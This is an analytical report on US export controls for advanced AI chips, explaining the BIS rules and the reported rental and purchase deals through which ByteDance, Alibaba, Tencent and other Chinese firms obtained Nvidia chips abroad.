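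Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells 100 servers to a company registered in Malaysia, and a chain of holding companies hides the Chinese parent. If the server maker had no reason to suspect the connection, it would not have violated the headquarters test under the 2023 rule, but it would have under the guidance. Ignorance would still matter in a criminal case, because prosecutors have to prove that the violation was willful. BIS would not have enforced the requirement if the buyer had been Malaysian-owned, so the server maker could face a penalty for one sale but not the other, even if the two customers looked identical. This makes it harder to accept that BIS was simply continuing the 2023 requirement.

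BIS ended the guidance by pointing companies to its rules on voluntary self-disclosure. A company that thinks it has broken the EAR can report itself, and BIS generally treats this as a reason for a lower penalty. The mention of these rules suggests BIS expected some sellers to find problems in their records. Greenberg Traurig, in a version of its analysis republished by Mondaq, raised the possibility of "inadvertent violations due to industry-wide confusion". But a seller who believed the requirement had lapsed would weaken its case by disclosing a violation. It could instead argue that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the rule, but it would have to explain why it thought the promise covered a Chinese-owned customer.

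General Prohibition Ten in the EAR forbids anyone to use, store, service or resell an item if they know that someone broke the rules in supplying it. A data center operator that learned from the guidance that its chips had been supplied without a required license might therefore have broken the law by continuing to use them.

BIS dealt with this by stating that the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips. It did not define the phrase, which Baker McKenzie notes could cover several kinds of company involved in running a data center. The relief applies only "until further notice" and only to operators who otherwise comply with the EAR. The statement doesn't mention new purchases or protect the company that sold the chips.

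BIS also offered no transition period for chips already at sea or for orders that suppliers had signed but not shipped, as a Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times pointed out. In BIS's view, the license requirement had applied all along, so there was no change to phase in. When BIS changed the rules in November 2026, it did include a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster.

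In early June 2026, officials were looking into whether companies had used the supposed loophole, Hawkins reported. The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia chips, before the guidance. Asia Times reports that officials were examining whether some of Megaspeed's chips had gone on to China, which would be illegal on anyone's reading of the May 2025 announcement. The investigation therefore doesn't test whether BIS would penalize a server maker that had relied on the announcement to sell to a Chinese subsidiary.

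### Could Chinese companies also order chips from TSMC?

McGuire also argued that the non-enforcement policy had potentially allowed Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made at TSMC legally without a license. The argument concerns the foundry due diligence rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 separately from the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centers. A foundry can overcome this presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer.

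BIS had reason to be suspicious because, in a case that came to light in 2024, TSMC made millions of processors for a company that passed them on to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how a Chinese company could get chips made by misstating their classification to the foundry, and how most companies outside China could order them without a license. CSIS concluded that the two January 2025 rules together closed most of these gaps.

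The presumption matters only if a 3A090.a chip needs a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it needed one for every destination. If BIS wasn't enforcing that requirement, TSMC could presume that a chip was 3A090.a and still ship it to a designer in Singapore without a license. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that BIS had arguably nullified the due diligence rule in this way without rescinding it. The BIS official denied there was a loophole.

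The argument about subsidiaries also applies to designers that are openly Chinese-owned. If the headquarters test survived, TSMC needed a license to send 3A090.a chips to Tencent's overseas subsidiary, just as a server maker did. Front companies are harder to deal with because BIS had said it would enforce the worldwide requirement only for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or the embargoed countries. If a designer in Singapore hid its Chinese parent, the presumption alone would not lead to a license requirement that BIS was enforcing. TSMC would be liable if the parent later came to light, but the due diligence rule was meant to catch such orders before the chips left the factory.

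The guidance did not address foundries. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, supported dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, but in the committee's *AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* he asked BIS to confirm that the due diligence rule remained in effect. He was concerned about foundries shipping unpackaged chips to unapproved designers outside China. In November 2026, BIS restored a license requirement for Singapore and other places and left some designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

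### How BIS reviews license applications

Sellers who accepted that they needed a license to supply a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary were unlikely to get one. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS gives case-by-case review only to certain exports from the United States to China and Macau. The table shows how BIS reviews applications under the rule.

| Shipment | Review policy from January 15, 2026 |
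|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a Chinese company in China | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| H200s from Taiwan to a Chinese company in China | Presumption of denial |
| H200s from the United States or Taiwan to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Blackwell B200s to either buyer | Presumption of denial |

Subsidiaries therefore faced a stricter policy than companies in China only for chips in the H200's class. The B200 exceeds the rule's limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth, so a company in Shanghai and its Malaysian subsidiary faced the same presumption.

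To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller has to certify that the order won't delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. It also has to list any remote users who are located in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

BIS may have favored shipments from the United States because they would bring in tariff revenue. On the day the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States to foreign customers. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Shanghai would avoid it. Baker McKenzie connects both measures to Trump's announcement in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. But revenue can't explain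 the policy on subsidiaries, because the tariff would also apply to an H200 sent through the United States to Malaysia.

The H200 is a 3A090.a chip, so a seller needed a license to send it to Chinese-owned data centers in Southeast Asia, and BIS would presume denial. After the May 2026 guidance, a commentator quoted by Asia Times suggested that these data centers might switch to the H200, wrongly assuming it was outside the restrictions.

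## What has ByteDance obtained outside China?

ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland from Nscale, a British cloud company. In March 2026 it was reportedly planning to rent far more in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore. In both cases the cloud company owns the chips and ByteDance uses them remotely. The headquarters test therefore did not cover either deal if the cloud company involved had no Chinese parent.

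The table lists the reported deals and projects.

| Deal or project | Chips | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of H100 servers | H100s | Contracted, from February 2025 |
| Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Planned in March 2026, possibly part installed by September |
| Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s | Planned in March 2026 |
| Nscale, Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200s | In use |
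| Nscale, larger proposal for Norway | 27,000 GB200s | Under discussion in April 2025 |
| Nscale, Iceland | Nvidia chips, number not public | In use |
| ByteDance's project at Pecém, Brazil | Not public | Second phase under consideration |

### The plan in Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal reported the Malaysian plan on March 12, 2026, citing people familiar with it. Reuters summarized the story that day, saying ByteDance and Aolani were to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* identifies the systems as GB200 NVL72s. Each of these racks links 72 B200s closely enough that they can work almost like one very large chip, and 500 racks would hold 36,000 chips, which matches the reported total.

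The Journal put the cost of the hardware at more than $2.5 billion, or about $5 million a rack. That works out to about $69,000 for each B200 and its share of the other equipment. Aolani's spokesman told the Journal that the company was operating about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The new racks would cost about 25 times as much as Aolani's existing hardware.

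The Journal also reported an earlier lease of H100 servers, from February 2025, and a plan for more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

Some coverage made the Malaysian deal sound like a purchase by ByteDance. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* is one example, although the article itself describes ByteDance as getting access to the chips by working with Aolani. The reported division of roles was:

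- **Assembly:** Aivres, a server maker owned by the Chinese group Inspur, builds the racks around Nvidia's chips.
- **Purchase and ownership:** Aolani buys the racks from Aivres and owns them.
- **Operation:** Aolani runs them in Malaysia.
- **Use:** ByteDance uses the computing power and, as the customer, pays Aolani for it.

It is less clear who would provide the $2.5 billion. Aolani could hardly pay for the racks itself, so it would need investors, lenders or advance payments from ByteDance. A long contract with a large customer can help raise the money. Nscale, for example, offered lenders its Nvidia chips, data center leases and customer contracts as security, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*. If Aolani did the same, ByteDance's promise to pay rent would help finance the chips, but Aolani would still be the buyer.

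Nvidia held that ByteDance could legally use the cluster as long as the companies building it complied with US export controls. An Aolani spokesperson told Reuters that the company complied fully. Nvidia and Aolani both stood to profit from the deal, but Nvidia's view of the rental matched BIS's position at the time. Whether the builders complied matters more, and that depends on who owned Aolani and Aivres. Being founded in Singapore doesn't establish where a company's ultimate parent is.

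### How much of it Aolani has built

Aolani's later announcements suggest that it had not installed all 36,000 chips by September 2026. That month, Aolani (2026) announced a collaboration with Nvidia to deploy 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000. This implies that Aolani had a little over 26,000 chips for all its customers before the expansion, including any ordered but not yet switched on. Even if all of these were B200s for ByteDance, the cluster was about 10,000 chips short of the reported plan.

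It is unclear whether the 22,000 additional chips fill the gap. They are Blackwell Ultras, a newer version of the B200, and Aolani intends to use them for AI companies, startups and institutions across Southeast Asia. ByteDance may have switched part of its order to the newer model, or the two companies may have scaled the plan down.

Electricity was probably not the obstacle. An NVL72 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 60 megawatts before cooling. Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). In October, Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts more, to start operating from the second half of 2027. Letters of intent are usually not binding, and these were for space and power rather than chips.

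The collaboration with Nvidia also changes who pays, at least for the newer chips. Nvidia and Aolani will share revenue, and Nvidia will provide "credit support", which generally means a stronger company backs some of a weaker one's obligations. Nvidia would then have a financial interest in how much computing time Aolani rents out, as well as in selling it the chips.

A month after Aolani signed the letters, the November 2026 rule imposed a license requirement for Malaysia, which made it harder to deliver any part of ByteDance's cluster that had not yet arrived.

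### Nscale in Norway and Iceland

The evidence about Nscale is better because the company filed documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned stock market listing. It also shows how much a reported deal can differ from the eventual contract.

In April 2025, Nscale was less than a year old and was citing a "pending partnership" with ByteDance as it tried to raise about $2.7 billion, according to an offering document described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). A longer version of the report in The Edge Singapore adds that Nscale indicated to investors that it would offer ByteDance 27,000 GB200 chips in Norway. A GB200 is strictly a module with two Blackwell chips and one conventional processor, so the offer could have included as many as 54,000 AI chips. Nscale expected the contract to be worth $2 billion.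 ByteDance acknowledged the talks but indicated that the figure might be too high.

The contract that later came to light was much smaller. On June 12, 2025, Nscale signed a $105 million loan agreement, with the Australian bank Macquarie as agent, to finance 2,304 B200s at its data center in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement refers to a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. in Singapore. Neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance (Dina 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*), but the Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary. The filings are therefore strong evidence for the number of chips and the type of contract, while the evidence for ByteDance's role comes from the newspaper's reporting.

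ByteDance had almost certainly begun using the chips by the end of 2025. Spring accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue that year. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, $24 million would rent 2,304 chips for a little under five months, which is consistent with a cluster that started running in the second half of the year.

Macquarie required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious configurations, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. A lender has its own reason to want this, because Nscale might lose the income it needed to repay the loan if the US government stopped the service.

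ByteDance's use of Nscale has probably grown since. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's largest customer provided about $73 million, or 52 percent of Nscale's $140.6 million in revenue. The prospectus doesn't name that customer. If it was still ByteDance, it paid Nscale three times as much in those six months as in all of 2025.

By December, Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). ByteDance's share of that total is not public. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the deals are at different stages and that ByteDance's deals cover capacity in Iceland as well as Norway.

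Nscale's debt gives another indication of the scale. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026), a short Chinese news summary, reports that Macquarie has lent $332 million in connection with the ByteDance contracts. The first loan came to about $46,000 per chip. At that rate, $332 million would finance roughly 7,300 B200s. This estimate is rough because Nscale may have bought other models or borrowed a different share of the price, but it suggests thousands of chips rather than the tens of thousands in the 2025 proposal.

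Nscale may not be able to keep renting the chips to ByteDance. On November 19, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nscale would have to apply for a US license to continue the service in both countries, and Faisal writes that operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get one. Macquarie can demand early repayment if export controls end the contracts. Nscale told investors it was confident it could find replacement customers if necessary, and it has much larger contracts with Microsoft and the American AI developer Anthropic.

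### Data centers and spending plans

ByteDance also has its own data center project at the Port of Pecém in northeastern Brazil. In November 2026, ByteDance was considering a second phase and looking for developers, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). A data center alone is not evidence of restricted chips, because TikTok needs many ordinary servers to store and deliver videos. But the headquarters test would apply if ByteDance wanted to install its own H100s or B200s there.

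ByteDance's reported budgets are far larger than the known contracts. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips in 2025. Spring's payments to Nscale that year were about a third of 1 percent of that. According to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips, The Information reports*, ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, so some of the rest probably went on chips for use in China. The budget therefore doesn't measure how much ByteDance rented abroad.

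In May 2026, ByteDance raised its planned capital spending for the year by at least 25 percent and allocated a larger share of it to Chinese chips (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Companies usually treat cloud services as an operating expense, so that figure may not include what ByteDance pays providers like Nscale.

ByteDance began reconsidering its Nvidia spending after the November rule. It is moving part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Two sources said it would spend more on chips it designs itself and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. ByteDance has not decided how much to move, partly because it is waiting to see how strictly BIS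 enforces the rule. Chinese factories also can't make enough chips to meet demand.

### What ByteDance wants the chips for

According to the Journal, ByteDance planned to use the Malaysian cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand for AI from customers around the world. The second purpose is easy to believe because ByteDance has more than a billion users, and running AI services for them takes many chips, preferably near the users so that answers arrive quickly.

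The first is harder to check because "outside China" could describe the researchers or only the machines. By November 2025, ByteDance and Alibaba were training large language models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. Around the same time, Chinese regulators reportedly barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, which gave it another reason to use data centers abroad.

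### When would a lease count as a purchase?

A "lease" can mean that a cloud company keeps the servers in its own data center and the customer uses them remotely, or that a leasing company delivers the servers to the customer but remains their legal owner. The second arrangement would have needed a license if the customer was a ByteDance subsidiary, even though ByteDance had not bought the servers. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, so possession matters more than legal title.

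Nscale's contract belongs to the first kind. Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary, uses the chips, but Nscale borrowed the money to pay for them, received them and houses them in Glomfjord. The deal would have been a purchase by an affiliate if Spring had ordered the same 2,304 chips from a server maker and installed them in its own data center.

On the reported facts, the Malaysian deal is also a cloud service, although the evidence comes from unnamed sources and the companies involved. If ByteDance owned or controlled Aolani, however, Aolani would be an overseas affiliate, and selling it the racks would have required a license. The sale would also have required a license if Aolani were only the named buyer and the racks went to a building that ByteDance's staff ran. If the contract let ByteDance take over the racks when the lease ended, the handover would need a license as an in-country transfer.

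ByteDance would not become the recipient just by paying in advance, guaranteeing Aolani's debts or reserving the whole cluster, but any of these would make it more important to ask who really controlled the racks. If the lease were long enough, renting would differ little from owning in practice, as iFlytek's employees said in 2023.

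## What have Alibaba, Tencent and smaller Chinese developers obtained abroad?

Alibaba, Tencent and the Shanghai startup INF Tech have reportedly rented restricted Nvidia chips from foreign companies that own them. The White House has accused another developer, Moonshot AI, of acquiring servers in Thailand, but little public evidence supports the accusation. Leases are much better documented than purchases by Chinese companies' own subsidiaries.

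| Developer | Location | Chips | Owner | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia | Tens of thousands on paper, deliveries unconfirmed | Megaspeed group | First agreement January 2024, a later one runs to March 2028 |
| Tencent | Osaka | 5,000 B200s | Datasection | Three years, $406 million |
| Tencent (expected) | Sydney | 10,000 B300s at first | Datasection | Three years, $800 million |
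| INF Tech | Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Indosat | Rental, value not public |
| Moonshot | Thailand | GB300 servers, number not public | Unclear | Unclear |

### Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed

Alibaba rents computing power through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a company it registered in Singapore in July 2023. Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by Alibaba Group, according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

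In January 2024, Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials later investigated over possible diversion of chips to China. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg the agreement let Megaspeed rent AI computing power to Alibaba. On June 18, 2024, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. The same person called the payment a deposit. New cloud companies often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

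Megaspeed also offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as security for Apex's money, and Speedmatrix pledged some of its equipment. The equipment pledge was still active on November 11, 2026, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). If Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took over advanced chips, that would be an in-country transfer to a Chinese-owned company and would need a US license.

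The sums grew much larger in 2025. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. The table shows the main entries for Apex, with an estimate of the chips behind each.

| Entry | Equipment or capacity | Probable equipment |
|---|---|---|
| $2.12 billion refundable deposit, March 2025 | 615 "computing modules" | 72-chip Blackwell racks (44,280 chips) |
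| $1.52 billion refundable deposit, March 2025 | 440 Blackwell systems | 72-chip Blackwell racks (31,680 chips) |
| $1.1 billion supplementary agreement | 44,820 petaflops, due by February 28, 2026 | 249 GB300 racks (17,928 chips) |
| $445 million agreement | 2,248 "computing modules" | Eight-chip H200 servers (17,984 chips) |
| Indonesian project, about $340 million | 625 systems | Eight-chip servers, model unclear (5,000 chips) |

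The estimates rely on prices and on what Speedmatrix bought. In July 2025, Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million, or $3.2 million each, about the price of a 72-chip rack. One rack provides about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), and 249 racks would provide exactly the 44,820 petaflops in Apex's supplementary agreement. Speedmatrix also bought 2,248 H200 servers, which matches the number of modules in the $445 million agreement. The Indonesian systems cost about $544,000 each, far too little for a rack.

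Adding up the last column would probably overstate what Alibaba obtained. Both March 2025 entries amended the same agreement, so one may have replaced part of the other. Reuters could not establish which transactions the companies completed, but it had earlier reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, enough to include both deposits.

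The best sign that Alibaba was already using some of the chips is a set of monthly service agreements from late 2024, each worth about $14 million to $16 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, $15 million would rent roughly 10,000 chips for a month.

Alibaba seems to have financed much of the hardware. The March 2025 deposits were about $3.45 million per system, or roughly 90% of what Speedmatrix later agreed to pay for each GB300 rack and its additional components. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The size of the deposits makes that allegation more plausible.

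The Apex contracts were for computing power and left the hardware with Megaspeed, according to Reuters' main article, carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The documents don't identify the final users, so they don't show whether Alibaba trained its own models on the chips or resold the capacity to cloud customers. They also don't show any hardware reaching China.

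BIS added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, citing a significant risk that they were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the contracts, but it called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba's denial is compatible with the records, because a company can rent chips abroad without diverting them. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing.

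### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent reportedly rents Blackwell chips from Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI data centers in 2024. Datasection owns the chips and keeps them in a data center near Osaka, according to Benzinga's (2025) summary of a Financial Times investigation.

In July 2025, Datasection agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million, and servers arrived in August, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A three-year, $406 million contract with one of the world's largest cloud companies supported the purchase. If the contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the customer pays about $3.09 per chip per hour. The contract is worth about one and a half times the price of the chips, but Datasection also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff.

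Soon afterward, Datasection and its partner signed an $800 million contract for a second site in Sydney. The first 10,000 chips there are B300s, a newer Blackwell model, and cost $521 million. Datasection planned to install them in 1,250 units with help from the Taiwanese server maker Inventec, according to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. In December 2025, people familiar with the project only expected Tencent to be the main user in Sydney, so the evidence that Tencent uses the chips is stronger for Osaka.

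Datasection announced the chip purchases and the contracts but did not name the customer. The Financial Times and the business magazine Barron's cited unnamed sources who identified the customer as Tencent. The Financial Times added that Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. When Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, about Tencent, he replied "I don't say yes; I don't say no," as Asianet Newsable reports. Nvidia did not dispute that such rentals take place. Its spokesperson said the export rules were designed to let approved firms build and run clouds outside controlled countries, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

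The headquarters test did not apply to Datasection's purchases if the company had no Chinese parent. The AI Diffusion Rule, as written, might have required Datasection to get BIS's permission for the rental, but BIS had announced two months before the B200 purchase that it would not enforce the rule.

Tencent has also rented from Nscale, the British company that supplies ByteDance in Norway, although the size of its share is not public.

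### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Tom's Hardware. The company's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai.

The Journal traced the chips from Nvidia to INF Tech. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, the Californian server maker that was also to supply ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia. Aivres built them into 32 GB200 racks, which it sold for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. INF Tech, a customer of Indosat, then used the chips. At 72 chips each, the racks hold 2,304, which fits the reported number.

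According to PC Gamer, Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had helped it secure INF Tech as a client. As with Megaspeed and Datasection, demand from a Chinese customer apparently led to the purchase. Lawyers nevertheless considered the arrangement legal because the chips went to the Indonesian company.

This case suggests that smaller Chinese companies also rented hardware abroad. A startup can get a powerful cluster if it convinces a telecommunications company that it can pay the rent, and that company is willing to pay for the hardware.

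### Did any Chinese company buy the chips itself?

The most specific accusation is against Moonshot. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of acquiring banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model. He also accused it of copying capabilities from a model made by the American developer Anthropic (Quartz, 2026). Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The same article reports a Chinese rebuttal dismissing the criticism of China's AI industry as a smear.

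It is unclear whether "acquired" means that Moonshot took delivery of the servers. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Kratsios alleged both that Moonshot obtained the hardware illegally and that it used the chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If that party was an independent Thai company that owned the servers, Moonshot was renting them, which US export rules generally allowed in July 2026. If Moonshot or one of its subsidiaries received the servers, the seller needed a license.

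Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, which would normally decide whether someone had broken the chip rules. A BIS spokesperson confirmed that the agency was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. The Next Web treats Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies could access the chips legally, but that assumes Moonshot got them legally.

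The evidence that Alibaba's subsidiaries bought Blackwell servers directly is weaker. It comes from US officials' worries that Chinese firms could have done so while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have bought them in that period, but it doesn't document a sale. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed don't document one either. Apex was renting, and its two largest deposits date from March 2025, before BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

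Alibaba has its own data centers where it could have installed Nvidia chips. Its cloud business opened two in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, in June 2026, which gave Alibaba its largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). By November it had added a third in Johor, its sixth in Malaysia, where it has run a cloud region in Kuala Lumpur since 2017. These openings don't show which AI chips, if any, Alibaba installed. Bloomberg's Hawkins reported at least one application for a license to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which suggests that Alibaba wanted its own chips and that a supplier thought it needed permission to ship them. Alibaba was also moving to replace foreign AI chips, according to *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

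Subsidiaries may have bought chips even though no purchases are documented. A subsidiary that did so without a license would have strong reason to hide it, whereas a cloud company that rents out chips has to disclose something about its contracts to attract lenders and investors, as Datasection and Nscale did. Even legal rentals can be hard to trace, because the companies that buy the chips rarely name their Chinese clients.

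### Why Chinese companies compute abroad

Chinese companies train AI models abroad mainly because they can't legally get enough of the best chips at home. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Chinese companies steadily increased their training abroad after that. The article, republished in the Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models, Qwen and Doubao respectively, in Southeast Asia.

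The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese businesses owned and operated. A Singapore data center operator called the region "an obvious choice" and said everything was legal. The operator had a commercial interest in saying so, but the description fits what is known about Datasection and Indosat. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the Financial Times, so it is unclear how much of the training for any particular Qwen or Doubao model took place abroad.

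Alibaba and ByteDance also use data centers in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside China, because they want a larger share of the global cloud market. Some of the demand in Johor comes from Singapore. Both companies are expanding in the Middle East and other regions too. Alibaba Cloud (2026) describes customers in industries such as logistics, electronics and gaming in its announcement of a global expansion. Tencent opened its third data center zone in Japan, in Osaka, and reported double-digit growth in the Japanese market, according to RCR Wireless News' *AI Infra Insights*.

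Foreign customers would give Chinese companies a reason to build abroad even without US chip controls. Alibaba's Kuala Lumpur region, for example, opened five years before the first controls on AI chips. A new data center in Malaysia is therefore poor evidence that its owner is trying to get around the controls. But the same Nvidia chips can serve foreign customers during the day and train models for the Chinese market at night, so having foreign customers doesn't prove that a company uses its chips only to serve them.

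### What stays in China

Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, industry insiders told the Financial Times, so they have to do some training in China. This includes customizing a model with a Chinese bank's customer records.

A company can still train a general model abroad on data that it is free to export, copy the finished weights to China, and customize the model there with a client's private data. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so they fit on a single drive. Customizing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it from scratch, so it is easier to do with the chips available in China.

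Companies are also increasingly using Chinese chips for inference (running a trained model to answer users). During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a faulty chip can hold up the whole cluster. For inference, a company can run many separate copies of the model, each on a small number of chips, and make up for slower chips by using more of them. Most Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia for training.

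Unlike developers that trained abroad, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for its low-cost models, was training in China in November 2025, people familiar with the company told the Financial Times. It had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips there before the US restrictions took effect. Huawei had also stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help adapt Chinese chips for AI. But in February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip, possibly in violation of US export controls. If that is right, DeepSeek can't have relied only on its old stockpile, because Blackwell came out after the first US controls.

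## How could companies with Chinese owners buy chips in California and Singapore?

Two California companies with Chinese parents have reportedly bought some of Nvidia's best chips. Neither needed a US license for chips delivered in the United States. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that agreed to rent computing power to Alibaba, had its chips delivered outside the United States, so the legality of those sales depends partly on whether it had a Chinese parent at the time.

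### A sale inside the United States is not an export

If Nvidia sells a server to a company in San Jose and delivers it there, the sale isn't an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, so Nvidia doesn't need a license. Even if the server comes straight from a factory in Taiwan, its destination is the United States.

A company buying chips for use in the United States doesn't need an export license, whoever owns it, because the headquarters test applies only to "destinations outside the United States", according to BIS's May 2026 guidance. A Shanghai company's subsidiary could fill a data center in California with B200s without a license, while its sister company in Malaysia would need one for even a single server. The parent's engineers could also log in to the Californian machines from Shanghai, since remote use didn't count as an export either.

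This gap follows from the definitions and, unlike the confusion of 2025 and 2026, doesn't depend on what BIS chooses to enforce. The November 2026 rule seems to have left it open. The new license requirements also cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A week before the rule took effect, senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

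Chinese-owned buyers in the United States are easier to police than buyers abroad. BIS agents can visit a data center in California without a foreign government's cooperation, and a US court can order the company to hand over its records.

A sale invoiced to an American address can still require a license. If a Chinese-owned company in California had its chips delivered to a factory in Taiwan that builds them into servers, the seller would need a license as BIS reads the rule, because the chips would be shipped abroad and the buyer has a Chinese parent.

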